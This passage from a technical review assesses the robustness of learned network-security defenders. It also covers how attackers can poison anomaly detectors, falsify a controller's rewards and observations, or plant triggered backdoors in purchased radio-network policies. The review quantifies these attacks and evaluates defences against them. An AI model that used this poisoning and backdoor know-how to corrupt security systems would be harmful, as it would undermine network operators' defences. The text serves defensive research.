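The two flexible versions generally worked well on changed networks. When King and colleagues shuffled the order of the hosts in CAGE 2, their scores changed by less than 2%, and adding or removing a single host usually had little effect. Both versions had difficulty when the researchers added eight users, which nearly doubled the number of machines open to attack. In Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator where a perfect score is 1, the best version trained on one random network of 40 hosts and averaged 0.996 on 50 new ones. An earlier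 design with a fixed list of hosts averaged 0.168.

King and colleagues created unfamiliar attackers by making B-line and Meander skip about half their turns. One of the two best entries in the original competition performed much worse against them. It has a specialist policy for each original attacker and a hand-written rule for choosing between them, and the rule chose the B-line specialist against the slower Meander. In the worst case, the entry's penalty grew by 1,982%. If the starting penalty was the 16.6 points this entry lost to the ordinary Meander over 100 steps, the final penalty was about 346.

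King and colleagues' defender lost half as many points to the slower B-line as to the original, and did about as well against the slower Meander as against the original. However, this was a fixed-size version of their design, which cannot handle a changed network. When they shuffled the hosts, it scored −1,951, close to the score for random actions. The tests therefore do not show that any one version copes with both a new attacker and a new network.

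In a stricter test, King and colleagues trained their defenders on only one attacker and tested them on the other. The defenders did only about as well as an earlier agent that did not use graphs. The graph-based design later finished fifth of 14 in the CAGE 4 competition, the best result for an entry without hand-written rules. But learning to defend networks of different shapes did not prepare it for a determined attacker, and it is the design that suffered the 930% increase under *Trident*.

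Dudman and Bull's system, TERLA, achieves the same flexibility differently. It condenses the graph into a fixed-size summary, and the agent chooses among five general instructions, such as "re-image the most compromised host". A hand-written rule then uses the alerts to decide which host that is. One agent can therefore guard any part of the CAGE 4 network, whatever its size.

| Defenders in CAGE 4 | Average score |
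|---|---|
| No defence | −6,650 |
| Five standard agents | −2,825 |
| Five TERLA agents | −2,773 |
| One TERLA agent used in all five places | −2,048 |

The shared agent did best, probably because it gathered experience from all five parts of the network during training. The TERLA agents acted in only 6–7% of steps, compared with about a third for the standard agents. But Dudman and Bull tested the shared agent in the same five parts of the network where it had trained, so the result shows that it can handle varied subnets but not that it can handle a new network. The shared agent's penalty was also about ten times that of King and colleagues' competition entry. Dudman and Bull did not test any new attackers. An attacker that set off few alerts might cause the targeting rule to pick the wrong hosts, because the rule ranks hosts only by their alerts.

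### Simpler rewards

The reward may also cause fragile behaviour. Standard rewards are dense, meaning the agent gains or loses points at nearly every step for many different things. Designers have to weight these things, deciding for example how many compromised laptops are as bad as one disrupted server, and the agent will exploit any mistake in the weights. Bates and colleagues compared dense rewards with sparse ones, which respond to only one or two situations.

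Bates and colleagues also needed a measure that did not depend on the reward. The standard record shows the network only at the end of each step, so it misses a host that the attacker compromises and the defender repairs within the same step. They therefore used the largest number of hosts compromised at any point in the step. The table shows the average of this number in Yawning Titan, across networks of 2 to 50 hosts. Each defender was trained and scored under the same turn order.

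| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 when no host is compromised | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 |
| The same, and −1 when all hosts are compromised | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 |
| −1 for each compromised host | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 |
| The same, plus costs for actions | 5.65 | 3.99 | 13.24 |

Both sparse rewards led to far fewer compromised hosts than the dense ones did. Even the best defender, however, lost five times as many hosts when the order of moves was random as when the attacker always moved first. A random order sometimes gives the attacker two moves in a row. Another sparse reward, which only took away a point when every host was compromised, produced the worst defenders overall, because that situation became rarer as they improved and left them with little to learn from.

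The sparse reward had a much smaller advantage in MiniCAGE. An average of 1.29 hosts were compromised per step when the agent received +1 for confining the attacker to the user subnet with no host compromised, compared with 1.41 under the standard reward. In the worst 5% of cases, the sparse reward did worse, with 3.11 hosts compromised compared with 2.02 under the standard reward.

The two defenders also differed in which machines they protected better. The attacker gained administrator rights on enterprise and operational machines about 1.6 times per episode against the sparse-reward defender, compared with about 30 times against the standard one. But it disrupted the critical server more often against the sparse-reward defender, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03. Bates and colleagues consider the sparse-reward policy better matched to the goals of network security because it mostly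 confined the attacker to user machines. An organisation that cared mainly about the server would prefer the standard reward.

These experiments do not show whether a simpler reward helps against an unfamiliar attacker. In both training and testing, the Yawning Titan experiments used one fixed attack strategy and the MiniCAGE experiments used only the B-line attacker.

### Brittle agents, weak attackers or simulator artefacts?

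The turn-order result is partly an artefact, because fixed turns exist only in the simulator. It is still a warning for anyone who wants to move such an agent to a real network, though no one is known to have done so in production. Turn order does not explain the sixfold losses in CAGE 4. Scores there include random noise and an undocumented penalty for restoring hosts, but both are far too small to explain the losses.

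Weak test attackers are a large part of the explanation. The standard CAGE 4 attacker spends much of its time exploring and picks its next machine at random, so a defender can score well without facing a sustained attempt at disruption. The hand-written attacker exposed this gap in testing with a few changes in priorities and no knowledge of any particular defender's weaknesses.

A stronger attacker would hurt any defender, however, so a larger penalty does not prove that the policy is brittle. As with network controllers, the policy should be compared with what another defender could have achieved under the same attack. Rice and colleagues tested a simple rule that sees exactly which hosts are compromised and restores them. Calculated from their percentages, the rule's score against the hand-written attacker is about −275, compared with −1,115.7 for the graph-based defender. A defender with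 perfect information could therefore have avoided most of the damage. A real defender sees only alerts, and the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from poor decisions and how much from missing information.

Rice and colleagues continued the graph-based defender's training against the strong, hand-written attacker in three separate runs, which reduced its average penalty of more than 1,100 points by only 72, 109 and 26 points. Against a milder version of the attacker, one run gained 70 points and the other two lost 52 and 124. This suggests that weak training attackers are not the whole problem, but the runs started from a policy that had already learned to beat the standard attacker, and training from scratch might work better.

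## Can an attacker corrupt what these systems learn?

The attackers in the CAGE experiments could exploit gaps in a defender's training but could not tamper with the training itself. Many systems are more exposed because they continue learning in use to keep up with drift, and some of their new data comes from the people they are meant to stop. A detector that updates quickly will adapt to legitimate changes in traffic, but also to changes an attacker makes gradually. Never updating it would avoid this problem but leave it out of date.

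### How far an attacker can move a detector

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how fast an attacker can shift one of the simplest anomaly detectors. The detector represents normal traffic by a single centre point, the average of past measurements. It accepts inputs within a fixed distance of the centre as normal and learns only from those. By moving the centre, the attacker tries to get the detector to accept an attack that initially lies outside this distance. In the basic model, the attacker knows the detector and its data, cannot alter old inputs, and sends every new one.

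Adding x to an average of m points gives a new centre:

c′ = c + (x − c) / (m + 1)

The detector rejects anything further than r from the centre, so one input can move the centre by at most r/(m + 1). If the detector starts with n points and never discards any, i accepted inputs can move the centre by at most

r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≤ r ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because each term 1/k is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between k − 1 and k, and these areas add up to ln(n + i) − ln(n). Each input moves the centre less than the one before.

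A detector that has to follow drift must give old data less weight. In the simplest version, each new input has a fixed weight of 1/n, however long the detector has been running:

c′ = c + (x − c) / n

Each input on the boundary can then move the centre by r/n, so i inputs can move it by r × i/n. The table shows roughly how many inputs the attacker needs when n = 100.

| Shift in the centre | Detector that keeps all data | Detector with fixed weight 1/n |
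|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 20 | 18 |
| 1 radius | 172 | 100 |
| 5 radii | 14,700 | 500 |

An attacker can move the centre of a true sliding window, which drops its oldest point, faster than that of the fixed-weight version, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two as essentially equivalent. Once the window holds only the attacker's inputs, they form a row with the centre at its midpoint. The newest input is r ahead of the centre, so the row is 2r long, and the centre moves 2r each time the window's contents are completely replaced. A shift of five radii would take about 270 inputs instead of 500.

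Real attacks may need a much smaller shift than the one in the last row of the table, where keeping all the data looks safe. Kloft and Laskov compared 20 real web exploits with ten days of ordinary requests to a German research institute. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, and at that distance keeping all the data hardly slows the attacker.

They also tested a detector that discards whichever old point is most similar to the new one, a rule they had expected to be harder to exploit. The detector started with 250 requests, and the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of that number, or about 5 to 88 requests. The attacker progressed about half as fast as the fixed-weight formula predicts, partly because each input had to be a possible web request.

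### When the attacker sends only part of the traffic

Honest inputs pull the centre back towards its starting point. Suppose the attacker sends a share ν (nu) of the traffic and has already moved the centre by a distance D. Each of the attacker's inputs moves it forward by r/n, and an honest input moves it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when

νr = (1 − ν)D, or D = r × ν/(1 − ν)

On average, the centre moves no further than this, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move it by about 0.05 radii, and one who sends 15% by about 0.18. By this formula, the 20 exploits required between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of the most distant exploit, the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. Sending 15% of all requests would take a lot of traffic on a busy public site, but perhaps not on a quiet internal server.

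This limit assumes that honest traffic always averages out to the original centre, so the model leaves out drift. If honest traffic moved towards the attack on its own, the attacker would need a smaller share. The model also keeps the radius fixed and covers only one kind of detector. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* extends this kind of analysis to three other detectors, including one based on the density of data around each point, and estimates how many corrupted samples an attacker would need.

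The formula also assumes that the detector keeps accepting all honest inputs. As the centre moves, the detector starts to reject honest inputs on the far side, which weakens their pull on the centre. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose stopping updates when the false-alarm rate passes a threshold, and found 0.5% reasonable in their tests. With that threshold, the limit for an attacker with 5% of the traffic would rise from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

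### An early test on a backbone network

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had already shown a similar weakness in a detector for large networks. The study used traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites. The detector relied on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across the network's links. It raised an alarm when too much of the traffic did not fit these patterns.

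The attacker controlled one site and added traffic there during the week when the detector was learning. This made variation along one route look normal, so the detector was more likely to miss a flood of traffic on that route the following week. Without the added traffic, the detector missed 4% of floods. That rate doubled when the attacker added an average of 4% to traffic on the links along the route, and reached 24% when the attacker added 10%. A slower attack, in which traffic rose by 5% a week for three weeks, gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection.

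Letting the detector use more patterns did not help. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) replaced PCA with a more robust method that gives extreme measurements less influence. Poisoning affected the new detector much less than the original, and the new detector raised fewer false alarms under attack. Such a method should help less if the attacker keeps every measurement within the normal range.

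### False rewards and observations

Controllers learn from rewards and observations, and an attacker may be able to falsify either. Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, tested both kinds of attack on an emulated network of 32 machines. In software-defined networking, a central program configures all the switches. The defender used that program to isolate and patch machines, reconnect them, or move a critical server. Without this tampering, agents trained with two standard algorithms, DDQN and A3C, kept 21 and 20 machines respectively safe and connected to the server.

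In the first attack, the attacker reversed the sign of up to 5% of the DDQN agent's rewards, choosing those that most increased its training error. This could delay learning considerably, but the agent still found the best actions. This may be because reversing 5% of an action's rewards lowers its average reward to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 of the true value, and if all actions are affected equally, the best one stays best. An attacker who concentrated the changes on a few actions might do more harm.

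False observations did much more damage. At each step, the attacker made one healthy machine appear compromised and one compromised machine appear healthy. With full access to the agent and a free choice of machines, the attacker cut the average number of machines saved from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. When the attacker could falsify reports about only four particular machines, the agents still saved fewer than half as many as they did without an attack. An attacker who planned the changes on a substitute agent did almost as well as one with full access.

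The attacker could change only 5% of the rewards but falsified observations at every step, so the comparison does not show that rewards are safer than observations. The false observations also affected the rewards, which depended partly on how many machines appeared compromised. Some of the damage may have come from misleading the agent as it chose actions, the way false measurements mislead a network controller at run time, rather than from corrupting what it learned.

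Han and colleagues tried to defend the DDQN agent by raising each positive reward by 5% unless the agent had chosen the action at random. The extra reward encouraged the agent to keep using actions that had worked. This defence made training much less vulnerable, but the researchers call the result preliminary, and they did not test it against an attacker who knew about the defence.

### Backdoors in radio controllers

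An attacker can also corrupt a controller before the operator receives it. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), the operator can run control programs from independent developers. Lu and colleagues describe the faster programs, called xApps, which use measurements from the radio equipment to make decisions in less than a second. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) argue in *ORAN-DEFEND* that training a good policy costs more than many operators can afford, so they will buy finished ones. A malicious vendor could then sell an xApp with a backdoor, and the operator could neither inspect the policy nor retrain it.

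Besides a malicious vendor, this scenario requires someone to produce the trigger later by changing the measurements that reach the xApp. Uddin and colleagues credit Lacava and colleagues (2025) with showing that such backdoors are practical on a real O-RAN testbed.

Uddin and colleagues tested four published types of backdoor using recorded radio measurements. The policy could either maintain service or degrade it, and received a penalty each time it chose to degrade it. Its total reward was slightly above zero without a trigger and typically fell to about −4.7 with one. Most of this drop reflects the penalty the researchers chose. In a separate test, the total under attack was −4.91 with a penalty of 0.12 and only −0.16 with no penalty. The figures therefore show that the trigger controlled the policy's choices, but they don't measure how much service phone users would have lost.

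### Removing the trigger from the measurements

ORAN-DEFEND leaves the xApp unchanged and cleans its inputs. The operator first runs the xApp in a trusted setting, such as a closed test cell, and records normal measurements. Each input contains eight kinds of measurement over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. ORAN-DEFEND finds the 20 patterns that account for most of the normal variation in these numbers, much as the Abilene detector did. During operation, it keeps only the part of each input that fits these patterns and passes that part to the xApp. It raises an alert if the discarded part is unusually large.

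The method needs only a few thousand multiplications per decision. In the main test, it restored the policy's full reward for all four types of backdoor. Its scores also separated triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly. The chance that a triggered input scored higher than a clean one (the AUROC) was 0.98 to 1.00, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

However, Uddin and colleagues had restricted the triggers in this test to the part of the input that the method discards, so the method was almost certain to remove them. They then tried triggers that also affected the normal patterns. The next table shows how much of the lost reward each defence recovered. One defence replaced the simpler cleaning step with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct clean inputs.

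| Type of backdoor | ORAN-DEFEND, restricted trigger | ORAN-DEFEND, unrestricted trigger | Autoencoder, unrestricted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Q-Incept | 100% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| SleeperNets | 100% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| BadRL | 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

ORAN-DEFEND failed against three of the four attacks, with detection scores falling to between 0.52 and 0.62, little better than guessing. It still worked against BadRL, whose trigger remained almost entirely outside the normal patterns. The autoencoder did much better, but the researchers did not test triggers designed to evade it.

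Even the good results are weak evidence of how well a cleaned xApp would run a network, because maintaining service was always the right choice in this test. A program that ignored its inputs and always maintained service would have scored about as well. A real xApp has to choose among many settings, and discarding part of its input might make those choices worse.

The alerts would also need further filtering, because Uddin and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of clean inputs exceed it. At one decision per second, that would produce about 36 false alerts an hour.

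### Searching for the trigger

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the trigger before the operator uses the policy. It runs the policy in a simulator and uses a tree search to look for sequences of outside events that make the policy's reward collapse. The search spends more effort on sequences that have already lowered the reward. The method requires a reasonably accurate simulator, but no clean data or access to the policy's internals.

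The researchers tested it on a simulated mobile network, using policies with backdoors that varied in how easily they activated. The table shows the share of searches that found at least one working trigger within 1,000 simulated runs. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second agent to find triggers.

| How often the trigger activates the backdoor | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
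|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Sometimes | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Rarely | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The search reported no triggers in policies without a backdoor. An operator could repeat it to improve the chance of finding a trigger. If each search had an independent 26.5% chance of missing a rare trigger, three searches would all miss it about 2% of the time. But the misses may not be independent, because some triggers may be hard to reach in every search. Chen, Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find every trigger.

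Plan2Cleanse can also protect a policy in use. When events resemble a trigger that the search found, the program simulates 50 alternatives and picks the action with the best predicted result. This kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second under attack, even with the less responsive backdoors, compared with 12.1 for a policy without a backdoor. Each correction took 26 milliseconds on average. xApps work on cycles of 10 milliseconds to one second, so this would be too slow for the fastest of them. The method also gives no protection against triggers that the search missed.

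### Limits on updates, trusted data and review

An operator can slow poisoning by giving each new input less weight. In the fixed-weight detector, if n is raised from 100 to 1,000, the attacker needs 5,000 inputs instead of 500 to move the centre five radii. But the detector also follows legitimate drift ten times more slowly. After a small, sudden change in normal traffic, it would take about 690 inputs instead of 69 to move its centre halfway to the new average.

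Limiting how much each source can contribute to training is a better option where the operator can tell sources apart. It reduces the attacker's share ν, which limits the total shift as well as its speed. An attacker with many machines or accounts could still get around the limit.

An operator with trusted data can test each new version of a detector before accepting it, by checking that it still catches a stored set of attacks and still accepts a sample of known clean traffic. This would reveal a shift towards accepting any of the stored attacks, but might not reveal a shift towards accepting a new one. Clean samples also go out of date, and testing against an old one can make legitimate drift look like poisoning.

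The trusted data must also be free of tampering. Uddin and colleagues tested this by adding triggered inputs until they made up 10% of the data from which ORAN-DEFEND learns normal patterns. With unrestricted triggers, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because ORAN-DEFEND had learned to treat part of the trigger as normal.

Reviewing data before retraining gives the operator time to notice a problem. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, and checking the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from it. To measure that rate, someone must first work out which alarms are false. Drift unrelated to an attack also raises the false-alarm rate, so this check could block updates just when the detector needs them.

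A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one could also miss a slow attack. In the three-week attack on Abilene, traffic rose by 5% from one week to the next, but by about 16% from start to finish. Comparing new data with an older, trusted version would make the change easier to see, although the reviewer would still have to distinguish it from ordinary growth.

These checks on updates do not help an operator who buys a controller that no longer learns. That operator can use a simulator to search the policy for triggers and a test cell to record clean measurements, but has to repeat both steps whenever the vendor supplies a new version.

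## How far can the published test results be trusted?

An operator who buys a finished controller has little besides published test results to judge it by. The results can mislead even when the vendor is honest, because a score depends on the simulator or dataset, the scoring rules and chance, as well as the system.

### Pitfalls in 66 security studies

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security for 11 faults of method, which they call pitfalls. They began with 1,603 papers and kept the 363 that had appeared in a leading venue or averaged more than ten citations a year. From these they selected the 66 whose main contribution was to apply deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to a security problem. These papers date from 2018 to 2025 and include fifteen on intrusion detection, fifteen on disguising malicious inputs and seven on autonomous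 cyber defence.

Two reviewers independently judged whether each pitfall was fully present, partly present or absent in each paper. Their first judgements matched in 81.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.71. The reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion and chose the milder mark when the evidence was unclear.

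| Pitfall | Fully present | Partly present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear evidence that training had converged | 42.4% | 28.8% | 71.2% |
| Training settings missing | 31.8% | 36.4% | 68.2% |
| Variation between training runs neglected | 57.6% | 9.1% | 66.7% |
| Partial observability unaddressed | 30.3% | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| States, actions, rewards or transitions unclear | 6.1% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
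| Changing conditions unaddressed | 34.9% | 19.7% | 54.6% |
| Source of the improvement unclear | 22.7% | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| No good reason given for using reinforcement learning | 12.1% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Test environment too simple | 18.2% | 22.7% | 40.9% |
| Task modelled incorrectly | 25.8% | 9.1% | 34.9% |
| Unrealistic assumptions about deployment | 15.2% | 13.6% | 28.8% |

Every paper had at least two pitfalls. The average was 5.8 counting partly present pitfalls in full, and about 3.0 counting only fully present ones.

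Training has converged when further training no longer changes the policy much. If researchers compare methods before then, the winner can depend on when they stopped training. For example, Rice and colleagues trained the graph-based CAGE 4 defender with two methods, one that learned from every step and one that skipped the steps when an agent was busy. They ran each method from the same four random starting points. Learning from every step was ahead in all four pairs after 100 updates, by 454 to 1,654 points, but behind in all four after 200 updates, by 81 to 212 points.

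Two policies trained with identical settings can differ greatly because training starts from random weights and tries random actions, so a single good result may be luck. Rice and colleagues trained the same defender three times for 2,000 updates, using a repaired version of its public training program. The final scores were −190.0, −218.7 and −316.7. The first is as good as the defender's published score of −193.7, while the third has a penalty over 60% larger. Two of the three runs were still changing when training ended, so part of the gap may reflect how fast each one learned.

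Partial observability can leave a policy with blind spots, and a test in the simulator used for training may never include an attacker who exploits them. McFadden and colleagues examined a program that searches websites for security flaws. Its state description merged several different inputs. When they gave each input its own description, the share of flaws found rose from 75.2% to 85.3% over 20 training runs. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (59.4–90.9% and 76.7–94.0%), so the size of the gain is uncertain.

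Testing under fixed conditions distorts a robustness claim more directly. A policy trained against one fixed attacker can learn that attacker's behaviour, and testing it against the same attacker then inflates its score. The MiniCAGE defender trained only against the B-line attacker seemed to perform well until it was tested against the Meander attacker.

### What random actions can achieve

A high score may have little to do with what the agent learned. McFadden and colleagues tested this in AutoRobust, an environment in which an agent edits the record of a malicious program's behaviour until a detector accepts it. They compared trained agents with one that picked its edits at random, over 20 runs each. Random edits achieved much of the result on their own, though training could improve it. Giving the agent full access to the detector's internal state did not reliably help.

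Much of the attack's success therefore came from the list of edits that the designers had supplied. This is still a serious weakness in the detector, because an attack that needs no training is easier to carry out. But it weakens the case that reinforcement learning made the attack dangerous. Without the random agent for comparison, learning would have appeared to account for all of the attack's success.

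An easy test environment can also inflate a score. McFadden and colleagues trained another program to find database flaws in websites. It found 88.5% of them on sites that did not filter user input, and 41.1% on sites that did.

The review's percentages describe prominent papers, which may be better or worse than the rest. The review excludes systems in which several agents learn together, such as the defender teams in CAGE 4. The reviewers also agreed less often about some pitfalls than others. Their first judgements about partial observability matched in only 72.7% of cases.

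McFadden and colleagues chose not to publish which paper has which pitfall, so nobody can use the review to discount a particular result. A pitfall is a gap in the evidence, and the result may still be correct. For example, a policy may have converged even if its designers never published a training curve. Knowing about the pitfalls does not always prevent them, since some of the same researchers tested DRMD with only one run per setting.

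### How CAGE 4 keeps score

The review says little about scoring software, which can mislead even careful researchers. Rice and colleagues audited CAGE 4 by running the two leading defenders whose trained versions are public, the graph-based one and the first hierarchical one, and recording every action the simulator carried out. Their results came close to both published scores. The graph-based defender averaged −191.3, against a published −193.7, and the hierarchical one averaged −131.3, against −129.5. Their criticisms are about what goes into these scores.

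Restoring a host takes an agent five steps. If the defender sends the agent another order during that time, the simulator discards the order without an error message and records that the agent did nothing. The team still loses one point if the discarded order was to restore a host. Ordering the same restoration five steps in a row would restore the host once and lose the team five points. The competition's reward tables do not list this penalty, and its documented observations do not show whether an agent is busy.

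Both public defenders avoid the extra charges because their designers added a check for busy agents. Rice and colleagues switched the checks off and repeated the test:

| Defender | Score with the check | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −187.3 | −286.9 |
| Hierarchical | −136.4 | −282.4 |

The hierarchical defender took the same actions in both tests, at every step of all 100 episodes. The network was equally well protected, but the penalty doubled. Without the checks, the gap between the two defenders shrank from 50.9 points to 4.5.

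The restoration charge also affects the published ranking. It makes up 41.4% of the graph-based defender's penalty in normal use, and the difference in restoration charges accounts for 40.3 points of the 50.9-point gap between the two defenders. These figures do not show why the graph-based defender restores more hosts. It might restore hosts unnecessarily, or it might let more hosts become compromised.

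The audit covers one simulator and two defenders. CAGE 2 does not have this problem, because each of its actions takes a single step. Rice and colleagues did not test a defender that uses only the documented observations. Such a defender could in principle track how long its own actions take.

### Is first place better than second?

The graph-based defender samples each action from the probabilities its neural network produces. The competition's test program fixes the simulator's random numbers but not the defender's, so the same defender gets a different score on each run.

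Rice and colleagues ran the defender on the same 100 episodes with four sets of random draws. Differences between episodes had a standard deviation of 21.0 points. The defender's own draws, together with everything the attacker and users then did differently, had a standard deviation of 59.4. Variances add, so the share of variation that comes from the defender's draws is

59.4² / (59.4² + 21.0²) = 88.9%

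The 95% interval for the share runs from 71.6% to 99.8%. A few extreme episodes contribute much of this, and the share is 72.0% without the five most variable ones.

The total standard deviation of one episode is √(59.4² + 21.0²) = 63.0 points. An average over 100 episodes therefore has a standard error of 63.0 / √100 = 6.3. When comparing two such averages, both errors count:

standard error of the difference = √(6.3² + 6.3²) = 8.9

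The top two entries in the competition scored −113.81 and −118.46, a gap of 4.65 points, or about half a standard error. If both entries varied as much as the graph-based defender, two equally good defenders would differ by at least this much about 60% of the time. Each entry would need roughly 1,500 episodes to bring the standard error down to half the gap.

The leaderboard does not show how much each entry's score varies, so the top two scores may vary less than this. Noise of this size is too small to explain the larger gaps, such as the 80 points between first place and the graph-based defender in fifth.

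How a defender turns probabilities into actions can affect its score far more than sampling noise does. When Rice and colleagues made the graph-based defender always take its most probable action, its score fell from −187.3 to −552.2. Researchers who publish scores seldom say which method they used.

Rice and colleagues also checked five published tables that compare CAGE 4 defenders or attackers. They checked whether each table reported four things: which trained model produced each score; how the tests sampled its actions and how much the results varied; what the score measured and in which scenario; and which attacker the defenders faced. No table reported all four, so none supports a fully reliable comparison.

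One table lists results for a team of seven defenders alongside scores from the standard scenario, which has five. Another gives the graph-based defender's recovery precision, the share of its recovery actions that were correct, as 61%, but does not define "correct". In the audit, 45.6% of its restorations were correct if the host had to be actually compromised at the time, and 71.6% if an earlier alert was enough.

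The meaning of the ± sign varies. In *Trident*, it gives the spread between runs of 500 episodes, which was 1.42 points for a retrained version of the graph-based defender. Elsewhere, it gives the spread between single episodes, which is many times larger.

### Faults in the data

Tests of intrusion detectors depend on recorded traffic, and some of the most popular recordings are faulty. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, wrongly assembled flows, inconsistent timestamps and labelling errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor. Both datasets were built with CICFlowMeter, which turns packets into flows. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) notes that this tool misinterprets TCP, the protocol that manages most internet connections, and that one of the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 did not work as intended.

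Other researchers have since repaired or replaced the tool and rebuilt the flows. Correcting the data raised Campos's best F1 for detecting attacks from held-out campaigns, and it also raised the best F1 for naming the type of attack from 0.506 to 0.896. *Network Intrusion Detection* describes a different rebuilt version and reports that every algorithm it tested improved. Wrong labels probably lowered scores both by teaching the model false patterns and by causing some of its correct answers to be counted as mistakes.

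The corrected data also has few examples of some attacks. The original dataset has 2,180 flows labelled as web attacks, but the corrected version that Campos used has only 104 because it leaves out failed attempts. Zaro tested on 32 of them, so each flow changed the detection rate by about three percentage points.

The corrected data also still contain many near-identical records. Campos counted about 231,000 port-scan and infiltration flows, but fewer than 8,000 were left after Zaro removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. A random split of the uncleaned version would therefore be especially misleading.

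Other faults raise scores by giving the model a shortcut. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined a newer dataset of 3.6 million flows from connected devices. Each type of attack was recorded in its own period, and for six of the seven types, 99.5% of attack flows came from a single machine. The next table shows LightGBM's macro-F1, averaged over benign and attack traffic, when it was trained and tested on separate recordings.

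| Information given to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Flow behaviour, application details, ports and machine addresses | 88.4% |
| The same without machine addresses | 88.1% |
| Flow behaviour only | 92.6% |
| Flow behaviour and time of recording | 99.3% |

The time of recording helped because it revealed which attack was under way in the test network, and it would be useless on any other network. Removing machine addresses changed almost nothing, although they looked like the most obvious shortcut. The apparent gain from dropping ports and application details is less certain, since each figure is an average over three splits and the first three rows have standard deviations of 6 to 8 points.

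An average can also hide complete failure on one type of attack. When given only data on flow behaviour, all four models that Roy and Minu tested missed every case of DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine contacts its controller through internet address look-ups.

Labels can also give models a shortcut. In the CIDDS-001 dataset, traffic arriving from an external server through the two standard web ports is labelled "unknown" or "suspicious", whether or not it belongs to an attack. *Machine Learning for Network-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) reports scores of nearly 100% with these labels and concludes that the models had probably overfitted. They may have learned the rule about ports instead of how to recognise attacks.

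Campos suspects something similar in the 2018 dataset, where a model was surprisingly good at recognising cross-site scripting. This attack hides code in the content of a web page, which flow records do not include, so the model may have recognised the attack tool's timing or packet sizes instead.

Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, calls such warning signs "bad data design smells" and reports artefacts that reduced classification accuracy by more than 90%. Flood also found that common intrusion datasets are less complex than even simple benchmarks in other fields. A high score on such an easy dataset is weak evidence that a model is good. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that, among detectors that trace chains of events inside a computer, simple models match or beat elaborate ones on many published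 tests.

*Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) points to a more realistic dataset, MAWIFlow, whose separate samples of traffic from 2011 to 2021 allow tests across years.

### Five tests for a robustness claim

A detector should train only on data older than its test data, and all network flows from one attack campaign should go in either the training set or the test set, not both. Campos argues that a dataset that does not identify campaigns may be unsuitable for a rigorous test, and that researchers should not relax the test to fit it. Researchers should also report detection separately for each attack, with the number of examples. They need to test controllers in fresh conditions rather than on replayed measurements.

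McFadden and colleagues recommend training the system at least five times, and 20 or 50 times for stronger claims. The three full-length runs of the graph-based defender had a standard deviation of about 66 points. If that is typical, the standard error of the average is about 30 points with five runs and about 15 with 20. Testing a single trained policy on thousands more episodes would not reduce this uncertainty.

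The results should include a simple baseline, such as random actions, a hand-written rule or an ordinary classifier. The baseline should have the same information, available actions and tuning effort as the system being tested. DRMD's supervised baseline did not meet this standard because it lacked the tenfold weight on malware.

The attacker should adapt to the finished defence and search again after every change to it. A study also has to state what the attacker can observe, how many attempts are allowed and which changes would still produce working traffic or a valid payment. Without such limits, an attack that succeeds in the study may be impossible in practice, and another may fail only because the search was weak. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 25 specialists who called for attackers that vary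 and adapt. They also warned against giving the defender "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised hosts that no real monitoring tool could supply. Several of the workshop's organisers also worked on the 66-paper review, so the two sets of advice are not independent.

Finally, a paper should disclose everything that went into the score: the exact trained model, the random seeds, the number of episodes, how the policy picks actions, the attacker, the full reward formula and what any ± sign means. For simulators like CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues would also have papers report how many orders were sent and how many were carried out. Hicks and colleagues also recommend measures that do not depend on the reward, such as which hosts the attacker reached and how often. Such measures would have shown immediately that the network was just as safe with the hierarchical defender's check switched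 off.

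## What have trials on live systems shown?

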